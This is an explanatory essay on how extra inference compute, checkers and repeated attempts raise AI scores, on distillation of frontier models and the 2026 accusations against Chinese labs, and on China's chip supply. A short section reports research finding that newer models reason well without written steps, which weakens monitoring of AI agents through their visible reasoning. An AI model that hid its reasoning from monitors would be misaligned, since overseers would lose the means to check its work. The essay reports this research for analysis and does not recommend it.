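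The operator can also give the same problem to many copies of the model at once and then pick one answer, either the highest-scoring (best-of-N) or the most common (majority voting). The attempts don't depend on one another, so with enough chips a thousand take little longer than one.

A checker that can evaluate unfinished work greatly reduces the computation a search needs. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so the model would write about 10,000 steps to get its first success. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately, the model needs only about 20. Game programs worked this way long before language models. IBM's Deep Blue examined over 100 million chess positions a second and used hand-written rules to drop unpromising lines of play. AlphaGo examined far fewer positions because one network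 proposed good moves and another evaluated the resulting positions.

A model that works as an agent can check some of its work against the results of its actions. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads before writing its next command. A programming agent can run its tests, read the error message and try again. Several agents can divide a large job, but only where the parts are independent. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can finish at most five times as fast as one.

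### When more attempts help

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 100, this gives

1 − 0.95^100 = 1 − 0.006 = 99.4%.

A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will almost always produce at least one right answer in a hundred attempts. But on average 95 of those answers will be wrong, so an operator who picks one at random will still be right only 5% of the time.

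The result depends on how well the operator can recognise a good answer. Take a checker that accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the proportion of correct ones is about

p / (p + (1 − p) f).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), and a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, only 34% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, 84% are correct. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 changes neither percentage, because the extra attempts add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

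Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. A correct answer with 5% of the votes wins if the other 95% are scattered over hundreds of mistakes. But if 20% of the attempts make the same mistake, adding more votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model attempt real software repairs that automatic tests could check. The model fixed 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. On mathematics problems without such a test, correct answers also kept turning up as the attempts increased, but voting and learned graders stopped getting better at picking them out after several hundred attempts.

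The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that people can trust a result they can barely read if a good checker verifies it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude and released it as millions of lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and is almost unreadable, yet the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it within a day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work for anything that one can definitely test. That excludes work such as legal advice and research plans, which is also hard to grade in RL because it has no definite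 test.

The formula also assumes that every problem has the same p. In practice, a model has almost no chance on some problems. If half the problems in a test have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, extra attempts can raise the score to at most 50%.

### What larger budgets bought on ARC-AGI

The best-known test of a large inference budget dates from December 2024. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The nonprofit that runs it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of compute, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 unpublished puzzles:

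| Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 minutes | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes | 87.5% |

The cheaper run stayed within the test's standard limit of $10,000. The other run used about 172 times as much compute. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. It halved the number of failures, but each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

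Compute alone could not have produced these scores, because GPT-4o, which had little training in long reasoning, scored only 5%. A model that solves a puzzle once in a million attempts on average needs 2.3 million attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training that raises its success rate to 1% reduces this to 230. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much that helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. Even with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the tested version failed to solve about 9% of a larger, public set, including some puzzles that people find easy.

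Results from 2026 show that how a model uses its computing budget can matter more than the size of that budget. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar environments where it must discover the rules without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra全面解析* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the highest model score half a year before GPT-6 Astra came out was 0.51%, compared with a human average of 48%. *GPT-6踩了脚刹车* (宋, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, at a cost of about $26,100, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, for about $18,800. OpenAI's software kept the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next and stored a compressed record of what it had found, so Astra did not have to work out the same things again.

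Newer models also achieve more in the same amount of time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Time is an imperfect measure of compute, because faster chips or software would also shorten the time per task.

For a given model used in a given way, accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of accuracy. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive this pattern from their theory. A better model or better software raises accuracy at every level of compute.

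### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Training compute and compute at the time of use both raise scores, so a developer can partly replace one with the other. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff for the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller language model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, though it used more total compute per answer.

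Which is cheaper depends mainly on how often people will use the model. Suppose that training took 10^25 FLOP, an answer takes 10^15, and a tenfold increase in either raises the score equally. Ten times the training costs an extra 9 × 10^25 FLOP once. Ten times the inference costs an extra 9 × 10^15 FLOP for each answer. The two are equal at

9 × 10^25 / (9 × 10^15) = 10^10 answers.

A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day reaches 10 billion questions in ten days. Beyond that point, training a better model uses less computing power in total than spending more on each question, so the developer should train the better model. A laboratory that wants to solve a few thousand very hard problems should instead spend more computing power on each problem.

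Developers had good reasons to favour training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that earlier models gave weak answers, users expected almost instant replies, and for many early uses, checking an answer was about as hard as producing one. Extra attempts often gained too little to justify the computing power they used. Better models and harder tasks, such as programming, have made them more worthwhile.

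Computing power spent at the time of use can replace training compute only within limits. No number of attempts makes up for a missing skill or a checker that accepts wrong answers. Very long chains of reasoning become expensive and can exceed the amount of text a model can handle reliably. Some work also has to wait for laboratory experiments or other events outside the computer. A cap on training compute would therefore be easiest to get around in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the work.

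### How much of the gain came from longer answers

In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated that reasoning models gained more from longer answers than from RL itself. He used Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called 3.6) and the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumed that Anthropic had built the second on the first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of answer length. Ord extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line at that length and the older model's score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement, along the line, comes from writing longer answers.

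| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Longer answers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest an even split between RL and inference. They credited RL with the improvement that remained when the reasoning model's "thinking" was switched off. But its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, and Ord attributes the benefit of that extra length to inference.

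Ord concludes that much of the progress from RL brings a recurring cost. The longest answers on the MATH test were about 30 times as long as the older model's, so each costs about 30 times as much to produce. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer answers with every question. If progress continues to depend on longer answers, costs will have to grow exponentially for scores to keep rising steadily.

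Ord's split of the gain between RL and answer length is less certain than the point about costs. His method measures RL's contribution at the short length and attributes the rest of the gain to length. His data include only one answer length for the older model, so they can't show how it would have done with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens had raised its MATH score by only 5 points, it would be equally valid to credit length with 5 points and RL with the other 29. RL and length are complements, so the credit each gets depends on which is added first.

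The numbers also come from a single pair of Anthropic models from the first months of reasoning models, and Anthropic may have changed more than RL between the two. A straight line cannot continue up to 100%, but Ord found that longer answers still accounted for the larger part of the gain when he used an S-shaped curve. He wanted to know how a tenfold increase in RL shifts the whole line, but outsiders lack the data to separate that effect from other improvements.

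### Turning answers into training data

Critics of Ord's analysis reply that a developer can do the extra inference once and train the next model on the results, so that later users need less of it. The developer has the current model attempt hard problems many times, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains the next model to produce them directly. If this raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 50%, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% for a hundred attempts before.

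DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go by having the program search for a good move, then training its network to predict the move that the search selected. A stronger network made the next search better. The finished network still played much better with search, reaching an Elo rating (a measure of players' strength) of about 5,190, compared with about 3,050 without it.

Developers can repeat this cycle only where they can separate good answers from bad ones, since training on unchecked answers would also teach the model mistakes. The cycle can reduce the computing power needed for an ability that first required long answers. It doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing power used for inference, because once a model can solve last year's hard problems quickly, people give it harder ones.

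### Reasoning without written steps

The newest models have improved a lot at answering immediately, which suggests that long answers are not the main source of ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to iFeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimate for the best earlier model in the tests was only about 6 minutes. AISI is interested because people often monitor AI agents by reading their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make this possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

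The main cause seems to be better pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss reason better without written steps, and that some changes in model design also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources and finds the same strong correlation with loss.

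Ord's percentages are a limited guide to later models because he studied the first reasoning models, before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly. Models now do internally some of what those models had to write out. That would fit METR's hypothesis that OpenAI's models have been improving more slowly at using extra tokens since their loss began to fall.

However, a model that writes nothing can still use more compute. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. With four passes, a token takes about 8N FLOP instead of 2N, without extra parameters or text. If the report is right, part of Astra's improvement comes from inference compute that a count of tokens would miss. The AISI result is also limited to mathematics. Software agents still need many steps because they have to see the result of each command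 before choosing the next.

### Capability and the number of chips in operation

A model's owner can copy its parameter file at almost no cost, but each use of the model requires chips, and the number needed can grow quickly. Suppose, for example, that a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, and that a million people each make ten requests a day, spread evenly over the day.

| Tokens per request | Typical use | Chip time per request | Chips needed |
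|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A short reply | 0.5 seconds | 58 |
| 50,000 | Long reasoning | 50 seconds | 5,800 |
| 5 million | A team of agents | 83 minutes | 580,000 |

The last figure, for a million users, is about half of all the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The same model could serve everyone at the first level but only a small fraction of them at the third.

Using more chips also saves time. In the o3 test, the high-budget run used 172 times as much compute as the low-budget run but took only about ten times as long per puzzle, because the attempts ran in parallel. Each puzzle would have taken nearly four hours on the number of chips used in the low-budget run.

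A model's best performance is therefore available first to the company that built it, and then to others who can pay for it. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power went into the Riemann proof. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that no individual could have afforded it. This is a guess without a figure, but it is plausible because a subscriber gets only a small share of a company's chips.

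Falling prices narrow this gap. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, it would take about three years and four months for the price of the more expensive o3 run to fall to the original price of the cheaper one. By then, a richer user would be spending the larger budget on a better model.

A chip shortage limits how widely an operator can use a model at its best much more than it limits the best single result. With 10,000 of the chips in the example, an operator could complete 7,200 of the 5-million-token tasks an hour. That would be enough for a national laboratory or a group of skilled hackers, but far too little to give every office worker in a large country a team of agents.

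## Distillation from stronger models

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's solutions instead of using its own chips to work them out. This lets a follower benefit from some of the leader's spending on pretraining, RL and long reasoning. Since early 2026, American companies and officials have credited much of China's AI progress to distillation, but several researchers think they exaggerate distillation's role.

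### Four ways to learn from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose a sentence could continue with "fell", "dropped" or "sank" (the numbers are invented):

| | fell | dropped | sank |
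|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Student's probability | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Correction from the full probabilities | +10 | +20 | −30 |
| Correction if the student sees only the word "fell" | +50 | −10 | −40 |

Training raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher gives "dropped" a higher probability than the student does. Training on the teacher's full probabilities raises the student's score for "dropped", but training on a single text in which the teacher happened to write "fell" lowers it. These errors cancel out over many texts, so a student can learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more text.

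Training on the teacher's reasoning usually teaches the student more than training on its answers alone, though answers are simpler to train on. For the earlier problem of how many whole numbers divide 360, the answer contains only the number 24. The reasoning shows how to get 24 by factorising 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, adding one to each exponent and multiplying 4 × 3 × 2, a method that also works for other numbers.

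A student trained only on the teacher's outputs can make mistakes the teacher never would, and it has no examples of how to recover from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own attempts at the task. The teacher assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, and training reinforces the tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student did. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gets 10,000 grades, whereas ordinary RL gives it a single reward. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, found this guidance much more useful on failed attempts than on successful ones, where it tended to be noisy.

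A company that pays for access to a rival's model gets only some of this information:

| Form | What the student learns from | Possible through a paid interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | A probability for every possible token | No |
| Answers | Finished text | Yes |
| Reasoning | The working before the answer | Only where the provider shows it |
| On-policy | Grades for the student's own attempts | A score for a whole attempt, but not for each token |

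Most leading American developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and their terms of service forbid customers from training competing models.

Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that a form of on-policy training can work with only the teacher's text. They trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that this model misclassified as the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in automatic ratings of chat answers. These ratings depend partly on style, which is the easiest part of the teacher's answers to copy.

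### What transfers in experiments

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the trained models about as good as ChatGPT, but the models improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge and coding, except on kinds of questions that the training data covered closely. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its ability. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help more than more imitation.

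Two things had changed by 2025. Teachers wrote out long reasoning, and the students were stronger models that had already learned a lot of mathematics. Three experiments from that year reported scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems:

| Experiment | Student | Examples | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
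| DeepSeek's distilled R1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 800,000 | not reported | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3, on-policy | Qwen3, 8 billion | not reported | 55.0% | 74.4% | 81.4% or 85.7% |

In s1, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student went from 8 correct answers on math problems to 15, compared with the teacher's 18. Training on all 59,000 available examples added only one more correct answer. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the student already had most of the necessary mathematics and learned mainly to reason at length. On graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge, it improved only from 49.0% to 56.6%.

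DeepSeek tested whether a small model does better by training on R1's outputs or by doing its own RL. A 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL, far below the 72.6% it reached through distillation. A longer or better RL run might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits may still take stronger base models and larger RL runs.

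Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) made a similar comparison. Training on a teacher's texts had already brought the student to 55.0%. From the same starting point, RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Alibaba could use the teacher's probabilities because it owned both models. A company distilling Claude through a paid interface could not repeat the experiment.

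The Qwen3 results also bear on whether distillation can add abilities that RL cannot. With 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 90.0% of the problems both before and after RL. On-policy distillation raised that to 93.3%. This fits the view of Yue and colleagues that distillation can bring in new reasoning, but the difference is only one problem out of 30.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a student's loss can be predicted from its size, the amount of training text and the teacher's loss. A teacher with lower loss helps up to a point, but one that is too strong for a small student can make the student worse. The OpenThoughts project, which built an open reasoning dataset, got better students from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the tests the project was targeting.

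A Chinese model that calls itself Claude has probably learned from some of Claude's text, but this is little evidence of how much of its ability came from Claude, because identity is easy to transfer. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a version of the open model Olmo 3 trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4 named Anthropic as its maker in seven of eight samples. Some traits can also pass through unrelated data such as lists of numbers, but Anthropic reports that this happens only when teacher and student share the same base model. A rival with its own base model therefore has to learn from the content of the text.

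### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek targeted reasoning and also used Claude to grade answers for RL. Moonshot and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

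None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. After the White House made similar accusations in an April memorandum, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", Lawfare reports.

The numbers have grown since then. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five:

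| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

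All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models in question and wants the government to act. They are also lower bounds, since Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns against their models.

Companies outside China also distill other companies' models. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

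### What the volume shows

The size of the campaigns shows that Chinese developers valued Claude's output enough to pay for it and break Anthropic's rules, but it is weak evidence of how much they gained.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, estimated how much training data the February figures represent in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's team had fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens of similar data and thought ten times as much would be reasonable. The 16 million exchanges would therefore be enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. They could not have replaced pretraining, because they amount to about 1% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro.

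Most of those tokens went to MiniMax. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on V4. But in s1, just 1,000 well-chosen examples nearly doubled a model's score in mathematics. A few exchanges can help a lot if a model lacks just one habit, but once it has that habit, even a very large number may add little.

Some of the exchanges did not produce training answers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, saving at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for developing models. This could speed up a company's research, but it is closer to hiring a programmer than to distillation.

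The September report strengthens the case in one respect. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning. Anthropic now says that several companies did obtain Claude's, and reasoning made the 2025 experiments work much better than those of 2023. Anthropic also says that in its own research, it got significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, including in areas that the exchanges barely covered. It published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were or how strong the student model was.

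### How much of the followers' speed it explains

Anthropic says that rapid progress at the accused companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls such "theft" part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

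The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in September. Their joint Cybersecurity Advisory (2026) calls distillation the core of six companies' development. Its evidence is mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and some of its details are inconsistent. For example, it says that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was out by then, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025.

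There are good reasons to expect distillation to help. A follower that can see good solutions to a new kind of task avoids some of the experiments that take up most of a leader's research compute. A company short of chips can also buy a rival's output instead of generating its own synthetic data, which Lambert describes as a shortcut to more compute. Anthropic says distillers collect new tasks as well as answers, which could help even a company that does all its own RL.

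Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial, because in RL a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model can't do it for it. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that distillation matters mainly at the start of post-training, where perhaps a million good examples give the model its first reasoning habits. More data, filtering and extensive RL follow. As RL has grown, those first examples have contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert also thinks that using a top model like Claude Fable 5 as a grader throughout RL would cost too much and produce unreliable grades.

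Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in February but still had one of China's most powerful models. The much larger July figure doesn't refute this, because DeepSeek had already released V4 by then. However, DeepSeek could have used other companies' models or exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect, which weakens the argument.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle a particular case. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and US officials singled out Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. But Fable had been available earlier, and Anthropic restored access around July 1 after the US government lifted export controls on it. Even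 so, a few extra weeks would not have been enough time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could at most have used Fable's output late in post-training, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on K3.

Moonshot credits K3's performance to its own design work. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that this work includes a training method that gets the effect of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised the release of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled from OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). The three agencies later stated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, but did not say how much the data helped.

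In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so quickly. Distillation works only as part of a larger training process and cannot copy a whole model. Toner considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and the theft of secrets by other means.

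Distillation did little for the weak base models of 2023 and a great deal for the stronger ones of 2025, so it depends on good pretraining and can't replace it. It probably helps a follower mainly by saving time and avoiding failed experiments in post-training, though nobody has shown how much time it saves. Even people who want firm action against distillation acknowledge the uncertainty. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed", and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher's outputs don't always improve the student.

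Test scores can't settle the dispute either. Kimi K3 scored 158 on the ECI and Fable 5 scored 163, but *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, points out that a narrowing gap doesn't separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they copied. A proper test would take two copies of one strong base model, give one its first reasoning examples from Claude and the other from an open-weight model, and then put both through the same RL. If they performed equally well, access to Claude would have added little. The companies that could afford this experiment have not published one.

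### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A day later, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gave a counterexample in which Z.ai's GLM 5.1, allegedly a distilled version of Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private cybersecurity test.

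The test has ten scenarios built from real vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A model gets full marks only if it finds and exploits the vulnerability by itself. The vulnerabilities were not public, so Z.ai could hardly have trained on them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly did better than Opus too. The previous Qwen model had done badly on the same test despite good scores on public benchmarks.

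Ten scenarios in one field are a small sample, and Lebovic says they don't represent the models' full range of abilities. The allegation that Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6 to make GLM 5.1 is also unproven. Anthropic's detailed evidence against Z.ai concerns June and July, months after GLM 5.1 came out. If Z.ai did distil Opus 4.6, the result disproves the claim that a distilled model is always inferior. If it didn't, the result shows that Z.ai could build a strong cybersecurity model without distilling Claude. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that Chinese models only look good on public benchmarks.

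A student model can surpass its teacher for several reasons. The simplest is that the developer can train the student only on the teacher's solutions that pass a check. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time gets it right at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time, so the student can learn from correct solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. A developer can also combine teachers with different strengths, start from a better base model, or continue training the student with its own RL. A student has surpassed its teacher at Anthropic, where a Claude Sonnet model was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. Lambert attributes much of this lead to good distillation from Opus.

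Surpassing one teacher is much easier than taking the lead. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1 on Lebovic's test. A follower must wait for a model to go on sale, collect its answers, train on them and release the result. If the leader tests a finished model for two months before selling it, and the follower needs four more months to release its own, the follower gets any ability it learns only from that teacher six months after the leader. At the frontier's recent pace, that is a gap of about seven ECI points. To move ahead, the follower would need its own research, pretraining and RL to add something no teacher has yet.

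A leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best model private, though it then earns less from that model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public.

Labs behind the frontier would still have models to distill from if they lost access to Claude and GPT. Lambert notes that the best open-weight models are now very strong, and that the strongest model is often not the most useful teacher. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also read its full next-token probabilities, which makes proper on-policy distillation possible.

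Distillation could still affect the frontier by reducing leading developers' revenue. Just Security argues that these developers can recover billions in training costs only if rivals can't offer nearly the same abilities for far less. If followers took enough customers, the leaders would have less to spend on the next model. There is little sign of this so far, since Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year in 2026.

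## What Chinese developers achieve with fewer chips

Chinese developers read the same papers as their American rivals, use the same public datasets and have plenty of good engineers. But since October 2022, American export controls have restricted their purchases of the best AI chips, so their results are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how much chips matter.

### The lag to expect if compute decides

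If chips decided everything, one might expect a country with few of them to be many years behind. It would not be, because better methods make a follower's chips more productive too. Suppose two developers have the same methods, so that only compute separates them. The leader's training compute grows g-fold a year, methods improve r-fold a year, and the follower has 1/k of the leader's compute. The leader passed the follower's present level

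log k / (log g + log r)

years ago. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress include threefold and tenfold a year. With those rates, the expected lags are:

| Follower's compute | Lag if methods improve threefold a year | Lag if methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 of the leader's | 9 months | 6 months |
| 1/20 | 13 months | 9 months |
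| 1/100 | 20 months | 14 months |

A lag of under a year behind American developers is compatible with chips being decisive. If chips mattered little, Chinese developers should be roughly level with American ones and sometimes ahead, despite having a smaller share of the world's chips.

### Where China's compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One likely reason for the higher share is that ChinaTalk includes capacity that Chinese companies rent through the cloud.

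Chips from domestic companies and rented capacity make up most of ChinaTalk's total. Legal purchases, mainly from Nvidia, and smuggling supply the rest. Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Trade records give the estimate some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

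Domestic sites are still small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Legal imports could raise the total much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

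No single developer has more than a fraction of the national supply. In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, but Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company suspended its next funding round days later. According to the minutes, as reported by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. OpenAI had nearly 90 times as much at the end of 2025.

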